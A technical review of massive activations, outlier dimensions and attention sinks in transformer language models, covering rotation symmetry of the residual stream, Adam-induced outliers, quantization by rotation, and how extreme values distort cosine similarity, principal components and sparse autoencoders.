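The low values in the newer Qwen models fit the gating experiments, but these models also differ from earlier ones in other ways. Most of their layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and has no softmax. In the 2-billion-parameter comparison, linear attention alone lowered the maximum to 510, further than the gate did. Mixture-of-experts models also have lower maxima than dense ones of similar size, by a factor of 23 in Qwen3 and 14 in Qwen3.5. Chen and colleagues do not treat this difference as a causal effect, because there are only two such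 pairs and the models may also differ in training.

Output normalisation does not always prevent massive activations, and Gemma 2 is an example. The limit it sets depends on learned gains, and contributions from many layers can add up. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma's maxima grow gradually with depth instead of jumping in one layer. However, large values are not necessarily important, as Owen and colleagues showed by zeroing them in Gemma 2 9B.

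The figure for gpt-oss-20b conflicts with the report by Qiu and colleagues (2026) that gpt-oss has no massive activations. Chen and colleagues measured a value about 7,200 times the median at the same token, and their 100 largest values were all above 42,000, so the result does not rest on a single reading. The two teams used different texts, and Qiu and colleagues do not say which size of gpt-oss they examined, but neither difference clearly explains the conflict. Until it is resolved, gpt-oss is weak evidence that a learned sink prevents massive activations. A learned sink also failed to prevent them in the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Owen and colleagues trained.

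Models that mix linear and full attention also show what the large values are for. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the sink token in ten such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In at least 99.4% of cases, the token's largest value peaked in the layer just before a full-attention layer. In a model they traced in detail, the full-attention layer then cancelled that value. As full-attention layers became more frequent, the large values persisted between them and came to resemble the long plateau in ordinary transformers.

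Moving the single full-attention layer to another depth during training moved the peak with it, which is good evidence that the model produces these large activations for softmax attention. Adding a gate to that layer made the peak much smaller but did not remove it, and the team saw the same pattern of peaks in released Qwen3.5 models. Gated models therefore seem to keep a weak form of the mechanism.

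### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations return even when the architecture removes the reason for them. The paper starts from the idea that the residual stream has two conflicting jobs. It serves as a scratchpad that transformer blocks overwrite, but it must also preserve the answer that the output layer reads. Massive activations might be a stable channel that forms in response to this conflict.

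To test the idea, Vemula split the stream in two. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream D. A protected stream C, which the output layer reads, only accumulates:

C_ℓ = C_{ℓ−1} + c_ℓ·P(D_ℓ),

where c_ℓ is a learned gate between 0 and 1 and P is a learned map. If the idea were right, C should contain no outliers.

The table shows the results at 290 million parameters, where all models had similar perplexity. The size ratio is the largest coordinate's average magnitude over tokens divided by the median coordinate's. The last column is the leading coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

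| Model | Stream measured | Size ratio | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | Residual stream | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams | Scratch (D) | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two streams | Answer (C) | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, stronger penalty on writing to C | Answer (C) | 6.3 | 4.69 |

C developed an outlier at the same coordinate as D, concentrated on the first token. Penalising writes to C made the outlier more concentrated. A model with 160 million parameters behaved similarly. Vemula concludes that the structure is functional, even though the outlier can be made smaller without harming the model.

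The experiment counts against the idea that the conflict between the two jobs causes the outliers, but it is much weaker evidence that models need them. Both streams feed blocks that still use softmax attention, so a head with nothing to add still needs a sink. P also starts as the identity map, so C may copy the outlier from D instead of rebuilding it. Normalising queries and keys, the comparison method, removed the concentration of attention on the first token without worsening perplexity.

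It is also doubtful that these are massive activations. The ratios are far below 1,000, and the standard model's concentration of 1.01 means its leading coordinate is about equally large at every token, as in an outlier dimension. Vemula trained one model per setting and notes that the largest is far smaller than the models with the most extreme massive activations.

### Deleting the values from a trained model

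Completely removing a sink from a trained model hurts its performance. Shi and colleagues slightly improved a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by mildly masking the first token. But when they masked all of the token's coordinates before attention in every layer after the emergence layer, average accuracy on five tests fell from 64.4% to 37.9%. They conclude that sinks are useful and should be weakened rather than eliminated.

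Fine-tuning the model with the full mask in place brought it to 62.2%, recovering about nine tenths of the loss. Most of the damage therefore came from the sudden change, and brief training was enough for the model to adapt. Recovery was less complete in mathematics, where a model fine-tuned with the full mask solved 14.6% of a set of school-level problems, against 20.3% for one fine-tuned normally. Full masking also hides the first word itself from attention, so some of the remaining loss may be unrelated to the sink.

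Suddenly deleting massive activations harms hybrid models just as much. Su and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer in six models. Mean accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, and perplexity rose from 11.6 to 20.1. When they zeroed four random coordinates instead, in two of the models, performance stayed close to normal. The damage depended heavily on the task. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 66.8% on questions about everyday physics, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest test of finding a fact in a long text.

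The opposite intervention, keeping the large values high in the layers between full-attention layers, raised mean accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1%, without retraining. A trained hybrid can thus benefit from more persistent massive activations, although this does not show that a model trained with gates would.

Perplexity and benchmark scores may also miss some uses of massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* links them, in theory and in experiments, to a model's resistance to inputs altered to cause errors. The reports of training experiments with gates and extra normalisation include no such test.

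## What the outliers do and do not refute about a basis-free residual stream

Adding a gate to attention removes most massive activations but leaves outlier dimensions in place, so something other than attention must make particular coordinates large. The cause isn't obvious from the architecture, which treats all directions in the residual stream alike. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in 2023, and later experiments traced most of it to how models are trained.

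### Rotating a transformer without changing its output

Let Q be a d-by-d orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Write each block as

F(x) = W_out·σ(W_in·norm(x)),

where σ stands for everything the block does between reading and writing. Now replace every embedding e with Qe, every W_in with W_in·Qᵀ, every W_out with Q·W_out, and the output matrix U with U·Qᵀ. The new model computes the same function:

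1. The stream starts at Qx instead of x.
2. RMSNorm without gains divides a vector by its root mean square, which depends only on its length, so norm(Qx) = Q·norm(x).
3. The block reads W_in·Qᵀ·Q·norm(x) = W_in·norm(x), the same numbers as before.
4. It writes Q·F(x), so the stream becomes Q(x + F(x)), a rotated copy of the original.
5. After the last block, the output layer computes U·Qᵀ·Q·norm(x) = U·norm(x), so the predictions are unchanged.

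Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this as a theorem in *SliceGPT*. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) describes such symmetries using "gauge", a particle physics term for redundancy in a mathematical description.

Suppose a stream had only two coordinates, with values (10, 0), and a block read them with weights (2, 1). The dot product would be 20. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives (7.07, 7.07) and (0.71, 2.12), and their dot product is still 20, although the stream no longer has one coordinate larger than the other.

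Learned gains complicate step 2. They multiply the normalised vector by a diagonal matrix, diag(γ), which does not commute with a rotation unless all the gains are equal. But one can replace W_in with W_in·diag(γ), set the gains to 1, and then rotate.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, the vector whose entries are all equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Even without this change, the exception to a basis-free stream is mild, because mean subtraction treats every coordinate the same way.

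The argument does not extend to the inside of a feed-forward block, where the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately. Rotating the hidden units before that function would change the result, so they have a privileged basis by design, unlike the residual stream.

### Why a large feature should spread out

The expected share of about 1/√d per coordinate comes from symmetry. The squares of a unit vector's d entries sum to 1, so in a random direction each square averages 1/d. At a width of 1,280, a typical entry therefore has a magnitude of about 0.028. A coordinate equal to half the length of a random vector would be about 18 times its typical size, which practically never happens.

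The same reasoning explains why kurtosis should be 3. One way to pick a random direction is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale them. Each feature then contributes Gaussian entries to the stream, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian too.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues trained did not behave this way. Besides the 20 to 60 outlier coordinates per layer, its activations had a kurtosis far above 3. A random rotation of the same activations brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values line up with the coordinate axes.

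"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first examined LayerNorm as a possible cause of the outliers. It describes a model trained with a version of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean and has a single gain for all coordinates, which makes the architecture fully symmetric under rotation. This model predicted text as well as the standard model, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

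The team next tested whether rounding was the cause, as Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose small ones when adding them to large ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The team rotated a trained model by a random matrix. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose slightly on average, by much less than it varies between random seeds.

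Because rounding might still matter during training, the team trained two more models that apply a fixed random rotation whenever a block reads from or writes to the stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read or write. After about a billion tokens, both had essentially the same loss as the standard model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates that blocks read |
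|---|---|---|
| Standard | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

Apart from rounding, the model with a shared rotation is the standard model in different coordinates. Its outliers appeared in the coordinates the blocks use, not in those used to store the stream, which is strong evidence that rounding in the stream does not cause them.

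When each block has its own independent rotation, the blocks share no coordinates, so one block cannot reinforce an outlier that another started. The outliers nearly disappeared without worsening the loss. Elhage and colleagues concluded that blocks build outliers jointly, and that the outliers are more a side effect of training than something the model needs. They suspected the Adam optimiser by process of elimination but did not test it directly.

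### How Adam singles out coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights θ by a multiple of the gradient, θ ← θ − ηg. If one rotates the weights, the gradient rotates with them and so does the step, so training follows the same path in different coordinates. Adam instead keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and takes the step

η·m/(√v + ε).

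The squaring and the division act on each entry separately, so the step depends on the coordinates.

The effect appears in a simplified Adam with no averaging, which divides each entry of the gradient by its magnitude. For a gradient of (10, 0.1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45°, the gradient is (7.00, 7.14) and the step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The same gradient therefore changes both weights equally if the step is computed in the original coordinates, but only the first weight if it is computed in the rotated ones.

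In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose that outliers grow because Adam takes disproportionately large steps where v is small. In their 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the coordinates with unusually large output weights in the feed-forward blocks also had unusually small v. This fits McClendon and colleagues' finding that Adam enlarges small, steady gradients. But the outliers could also cause the small gradients, because enlarging a coordinate that already dominates the normalised vector hardly affects the loss.

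### Training without Adam

Kaul and colleagues tested the optimiser's effect directly by training the same 130-million-parameter design with several different optimisers. All the models in the table have a single gain per normalisation step and a modified softmax, described below. The two SGD models trained eight times as long as the others, because transformers learn slowly with SGD.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
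|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp (uses v but not m) | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

SGD with momentum reached the best perplexity of the four, so poor training does not explain its low kurtosis. RMSProp's result suggests that dividing by √v is enough to produce outliers.

A replication using a 12-million-parameter model, trained on simple children's stories, controlled for loss more closely. Training with SGD and momentum continued until it reached the same loss as training with Adam, which took about 16 times as many steps. Kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 3 with SGD.

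A model can do without outliers while its optimiser still benefits from well-chosen coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well when they randomly rotate the space of weights, although some structured rotations preserve or improve its performance. The SOAP results of He and colleagues are consistent with this, since SOAP derives its rotation from the gradients instead of choosing it at random.

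### A rotated Adam and a modified softmax

Kaul and colleagues designed the optimiser OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without its outliers. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before updating the weights.

They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

exp(zᵢ)/(1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)).

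The weights can then sum to less than 1, so a head can ignore all tokens. This is equivalent to adding an extra key and value fixed at zero, which Sun and colleagues (2024) tried in GPT-2. The next table shows the effects of the two changes on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. The last column gives the share of cases, over all heads and positions, in which the first token received the most attention.

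| Change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% |
| Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% |
| Both | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% |

Softmax-1 mainly affects the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly affects the others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier dimensions are unrelated and need separate remedies. The GPT-2 results support this and help explain why removing sinks does not remove outlier dimensions. With softmax-1 alone, the average maximum at the first token fell from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the 968 at other tokens, so the first token no longer stood out. Massive activations still formed, however, in the experiment by Sun and colleagues (2024).

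In a Llama-style model of the same size, by contrast, the two phenomena seem to interact. OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at ordinary tokens almost unchanged, at 169.5 compared with 170.0. Softmax-1 alone did not reduce it either, but the two changes together reduced it to 6.9.

OrthoAdam also raised perplexity slightly, by 0.2 to 0.5, in the GPT-2 models where the team tested it with the softmax unchanged. Adding softmax-1 roughly offset the increase. This fits the finding that random rotations make Adam slightly worse.

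### Gains can bring the outliers back

OrthoAdam works only if each normalisation step has a single gain. The table gives kurtosis for 130-million-parameter models with softmax-1.

| Normalisation | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, one gain in total | 140.0 | 3.0 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |

With one gain per coordinate, the rotated optimiser did worse than ordinary Adam. One can fold the gains into the weights after training, so they do not change which functions the model can represent. They can still make the rotated optimiser do worse because they give each coordinate its own parameter during training, which is enough to break the rotational symmetry.

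This changes how to read the earlier result that ruled out LayerNorm as a cause. Elhage and colleagues showed that Adam can produce outliers without a separate gain for each coordinate, but separate gains may still contribute. The SGD results in the table above don't settle this, because those models also had a single gain. Most released models combine Adam or a similar optimiser with one gain per coordinate, so blaming Adam alone for their outliers is too simple. Park and colleagues changed both the optimiser and the gains when they trained outlier-free models on a trillion tokens.

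The combined changes make quantization much easier. The table gives perplexity after Kaul and colleagues rounded only the weights to 4 bits with the shifted-range method. Before rounding, the changed and unchanged models differed in perplexity by at most about 0.1. The kurtosis columns describe the unchanged models.

| Model | Width | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Before rounding | 4-bit, unchanged | 4-bit, both changes |
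|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 512 | 313.8 | 77.9 | 31.9 | 68.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 768 | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 | 680 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 1,024 | 820.3 | 161.8 | 16.4 | 118,507 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 2,048 | 1,656.5 | 351.9 | 13.4 | 3,578 | 13.6 |
| Llama-style, 130M | 768 | 435.0 | 170.0 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

The Llama-style model survives 4-bit rounding without any changes, although its kurtosis is about the same as that of the GPT-2 model of equal size. The rounding affects only weights, so the extreme weights that accompany the outliers probably cause the damage in GPT-2, and high kurtosis in the activations does not always come with equally harmful weights.

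### Rotating models that already have outliers

Quantization researchers rely on the rotation symmetry in much larger models, and their results show that it holds in practice. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) folded the gains of Llama-2 models into their weights, then rotated the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix. The entries of this matrix all have magnitude 1/√d, so the rotation spreads each outlier across every coordinate in equal magnitude. With weights, activations and stored keys and values rounded to 8 bits, perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.50 at 7 billion parameters and from 3.32 to 3.33 at 70 billion.

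Ordinary 8-bit rounding also works on LLaMA2-7B, so the 4-bit results are a better test of what the rotation adds. At 4 bits, the model had a perplexity of 6.10 with the rotation and a more careful way of rounding the weights. SmoothQuant, which rescales coordinates without mixing them, gave 83.12. Another method, which kept 256 outlier coordinates at higher precision, gave 8.87.

Rotating the stream adds no computation when the model runs, because the rotation is merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. But Ashkboos and colleagues had to add a multiplication after the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward blocks, because no rotation can be moved through that function.

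SliceGPT shrinks models by rotating the stream so that its coordinates become principal components, then deleting those along which activations vary least. Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on test questions after losing up to 25% of their parameters this way. OPT uses LayerNorm, so the conversion to RMSNorm also works in a large model.

Rotation removes the outliers' alignment with the axes almost completely. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured kurtosis above 200 in many layers of LLaMA-2 7B and about 3 in all of them after a random rotation. But the choice of coordinates still matters when the numbers are rounded. Across 100 random rotations of this model, 4-bit accuracy varied by up to 13 points. With a learned rotation, the rounded model reached an average accuracy of 64.0, compared with 66.9 before rounding.

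Rotation does not remove massive activations in the same sense, because it cannot change a vector's length. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the first token has values of 2,557 and −1,507. After a random rotation, its coordinates typically have a magnitude of around 46, while those of ordinary tokens stay around 0.2. The largest rotated coordinate would be about 175. With a Hadamard matrix, every coordinate has a magnitude close to (2,557 ± 1,507)/64, so the largest is about 64, and 4-bit levels can be much closer together.

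*DFRot* (2024) confirms that Hadamard rotations clearly outperform random ones in 4-bit LLaMA models because of the tokens with massive activations. The gap vanished when the researchers kept those tokens in 16-bit form.

A massive activation is therefore a very long vector whose direction is aligned with one or two axes. Rotation removes this alignment but preserves the vector's length and its direction relative to other vectors. The attention sink works just as well in the rotated model, because heads compare directions and don't depend on alignment with the axes.

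### Three claims about the basis

Researchers use "no privileged basis" for at least three different claims, and the outliers refute only one of them.

The architecture still prefers no basis, apart from the exceptions for LayerNorm and gains. This follows from algebra, so it holds at every model size, and the rotated models with 200 million to 70 billion parameters behave as it predicts. It also means that outliers do not contradict the idea that a direction can carry information wherever it points.

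The coordinates of the residual stream are not statistically alike in models trained in the usual way, including one with only 12 million parameters. They become nearly alike with a different optimiser and a single gain, so the differences come from how a model is trained rather than from transformers in general.

This departure seems to grow with scale, but kurtosis, the usual measure, exaggerates the growth. Kurtosis over a token's coordinates cannot exceed roughly the width d. Kaul and colleagues show that if a vector consists of Gaussian noise plus one coordinate of size d, its kurtosis is about d − 4. A wider model can therefore have higher kurtosis even when one coordinate dominates to the same extent.

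Dividing the kurtosis of the unchanged GPT-2 models by their width removes most of the trend at ordinary tokens. The ratio is 0.15 at 60 million parameters, 0.18 at 130 million, 0.16 at 350 million and 0.17 at 1.4 billion. A single coordinate holding 40% of the vector's squared length would give about the same ratio. At the first token, the ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.81. The models also differ in how much data they were trained on, from 21 to 126 billion tokens.

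Even the raw trend with model size does not hold across training recipes. Kaul and colleagues measured an average kurtosis of 55 in Llama-3.1-8B, lower than the 77.9 they measured at ordinary tokens in their 60-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

It is still unclear whether single coordinates carry meaning. Setting outlier dimensions to zero severely damages the model, and Rudman and colleagues argue that in fine-tuned models these dimensions encode knowledge about the task. But Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are artefacts of the optimiser, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input.

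Neither observation is decisive, because a model can depend on a constant that carries no information about the text, and a coordinate that is always large can still vary informatively around its average. The outlier coordinates also differ between random seeds, so any meaning they have is specific to one trained model rather than set by the architecture. A fair test would compare the information about the text in an outlier coordinate with that in other directions of the same variance, at several model sizes. The rotation experiments do not make that comparison, so they cannot show whether single coordinates carry more meaning in larger models.

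### Privileged directions are a different matter

Two works from 2026 use "privileged" for structures unrelated to coordinates. In a post about 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, Guda removes the output matrix's direction for the token the model is about to predict, then sorts the rest of the stream by how much it varies across prompts.

Scrambling the highest-variance directions throughout generation changed the first token for 64% of prompts, and the text diverged at token 1.17 on average. When 12 random directions were scrambled instead, the text diverged at about token 23 on average. Random directions vary much less across prompts, so scrambling them disturbs the model less, which may explain part of the difference.

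In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is usually within about a degree of 90°. A nearly right angle between the predicted token's direction and the main axes of variation is therefore to be expected, though Guda also finds the measured angles of 84° to 87° striking.

The experiments above show that trained models behave as the rotation argument predicts, contrary to the suggestion at the start of the post. The unexpected part is how their activations line up with the axes. Guda's own measurements use angles, variances and principal components, which come out the same in any rotated copy of a model, so the measurements are compatible with a basis-free residual stream.

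The post cites *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper that finds a set of directions linked to words the model is ready to output. For each layer, the researchers compute J, the average effect of a small change in that layer's stream on the final stream, and multiply it by the output matrix U. Each row of U·J is the direction for one token. The paper calls these directions mechanistically privileged because they interact with the model's weights more broadly than other directions.

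The tokens' directions are not coordinates either. Rotating the model turns U into U·Qᵀ and J into Q·J·Qᵀ, so U·J becomes U·J·Qᵀ, and every token's direction rotates with the stream. The vocabulary also has more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so the directions could not all be separate axes.

Guda found that the highest-variance group had an effective dimension of about 4 in ten instruction-tuned models, with no clear relation to width. Ten models are too few to rule out a modest trend. The effective dimension also depends on the prompts, and was larger when Guda used a more varied set.

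## Effects on similarity measures, principal components and sparse autoencoders

Cosine similarity, the variance along principal components and squared error each sum products or squares over all coordinates, so they depend on how large the extreme values are but not on which coordinates hold them. When squared, a value 60 times the usual size contributes 3,600 times as much as an ordinary one.

### Cosine similarity

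The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Take two vectors of width 4,096 whose entries are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each has a length of about 64, and their similarity is usually within 0.02 of zero. Now set one coordinate to −60 in both vectors:

cosine ≈ 60²/(60² + 4,095) = 3,600/7,695 ≈ 0.47.

A single coordinate makes two unrelated vectors look fairly similar.

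An outlier with the same value at every token only compresses the range of similarity scores. If the other coordinates of two tokens have a correlation of ρ, the tokens' similarity is about 0.47 + 0.53ρ, so related tokens still score higher than unrelated ones. An outlier that varies between tokens can change this order. For example, if two tokens have ρ = 0.5 but the outlier coordinate is −60 at one and 0 at the other, their similarity is about 0.36, lower than the 0.47 for two unrelated tokens that both have the outlier.

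Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in trained models. They split the cosine into each coordinate's contribution, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The four transformers they tested all had 12 layers and a width of 768. The last column of the table gives the share of variation in the original similarities that similarities computed without three of the coordinates still explain.

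| Model and layer | Mean similarity of random pairs | Share from largest coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23.2% |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15.0% |

In BERT, three coordinates almost completely determine which pairs of vectors count as similar. Older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, do not have this problem. With three coordinates removed, their remaining coordinates still explained at least 95% of the variation in similarity.

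Both massive activations and outlier dimensions contribute to this. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of other tokens. In the last layer of XLNet, by contrast, one coordinate averaged 180 over all tokens, while the others averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs:

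- Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It was the most successful method and improved the match in every layer except the early ones of BERT.
- Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also vary a great deal.
- Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components usually worked, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.
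- Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising did.

Before correction, the last layers seemed to represent word meaning poorly. Afterwards, they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers.

Standardising requires estimating a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate in every layer from a sample of text. Ranking needs no such sample but discards the sizes of the values. Standardising also gives coordinates that hardly vary the same weight as all others, and it relies on the outliers lining up with the axes. If the model were rotated, standardising would still remove an outlier's average but not its variation, which the rotation would spread over all coordinates. Removing principal components works equally well however the model is rotated.

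In current models, too, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, contains little of what many analyses look for. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained linear classifiers to recognise topic, sentiment and emotion from the middle layers of eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. When they then removed PC1, average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, PC1 did help to predict each token's position. A linear prediction explained 95% of the variance in position with PC1 and 74% without it.

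### Principal components and effective rank

A single very long vector can create a dominant principal component. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used this in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* to explain why a text's activations seem to occupy very few directions in the middle layers, a pattern called a compression valley.

Let X be the matrix with one row per token, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values in decreasing order. The share of the total squared size along direction j is pⱼ = σⱼ²/Σσ², and the entropy is

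H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

If H is computed with natural logarithms, e^H is the effective rank. It is 1 if all tokens lie along one direction, and it equals the number of directions if every direction has an equal share.

The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all vectors v of length 1. Choosing v along the first token's vector gives a lower bound:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

M is the first token's squared length, and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The factor α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first.

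In the LLaMA2-7B example, with values of 2,557 and −1,507, M is about 8.8 million. An ordinary token with entries around 0.3 has a squared length of about 369, so R is about 377,000 in a text of 1,024 tokens. Even with α = 0, the first direction holds at least 96% of the total, and the effective rank cannot exceed about 1.6. Without the first token, the remaining 1,023 vectors would have an effective rank of about 900 if they pointed in random directions.

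Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Entropy fell in the same layers where the first token's vector suddenly grew, and the correlation between the two changes averaged −0.9. They saw the same pattern in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, which they tested on a single problem. They also found massive activations in gpt-oss-20b despite its learned sink. This agrees with the measurement by Chen, Tian and colleagues but not with the report by Qiu, Huang and colleagues.

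To test the cause of the drop in entropy, they removed what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper gives these values in bits, but its plots label them as normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. Normalised entropy is more plausible, because an entropy of 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of only 1.4.

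Low entropy for a whole text does not show that the model has compressed the tokens other than the extreme ones. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean activation, then calculated the first principal component's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens, with and without the first position. Subtracting the mean hardly weakens the effect of a rare extreme token.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without other special tokens |
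|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual start-of-text token, nearly all the apparent compression comes from one token. In Pythia and Qwen, PC1 remains dominant because enough later tokens also have extreme values.

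Linear classifiers work best on the middle layers, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps with tasks such as classifying texts. But in the experiment described above, the classifiers worked equally well without PC1, so the low entropy itself is probably not why they work best there. Massive activations could still help indirectly by limiting how much attention mixes the tokens.

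The simplest correction is to leave out the first token, which takes no extra computation, but the table shows that this works only in some models. Another is to normalise all token vectors to the same length first, as the model does before each block reads the stream. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share reached 93% in the middle layers but was only 6% after the final normalisation. Normalising matches what the blocks receive, since Sun and colleagues (2026) showed that it turns an extreme token into a nearly constant vector of ordinary length. However, it removes all information about length.

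Researchers who keep the first token need texts of equal length to compare models fairly. For Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% with 128-token texts to 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049, because a longer text contains more ordinary tokens for each extreme one.

### Squared error in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few of them for each token. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of mostly zero coefficients f, and the decoder computes

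x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping f sparse.

The squared length of the first token in the LLaMA2-7B example is about 24,000 times that of an ordinary token. Reconstructing it with an error of 1% of its length adds about 880 to the loss, more than returning zero for two ordinary tokens would. A dictionary that reconstructed only the first token and returned zero for the other 1,023 would account for 96% of the total squared length.

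The usual quality score, the share of variance explained, has the same weakness. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere).

Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using at most 64 features per token. The dictionaries reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the overall score depended mostly on w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

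### Unstable features

Massive activations also affect which features look important. Suppose a token has a value of 60 along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 with a coefficient of 60 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and coefficients of 50, because their second components cancel:

50·(0.6, 0.8) + 50·(0.6, −0.8) = (60, 0).

The squared error is zero either way, and there are infinitely many other solutions. Removing one of the two features leaves an error of 40 in the second direction, which may be unrelated to PC1, so the removed feature looks very important to the model.

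Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries per model with different random seeds and ranked features by how much removing each one increased the model's loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Model size made little difference, with 9% of the top 50 having a match in Pythia-160M and 10% in Pythia-6.9B. In the two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 accounts for 70% to 78% of the variance, more than 80% of the top 50 had a match.

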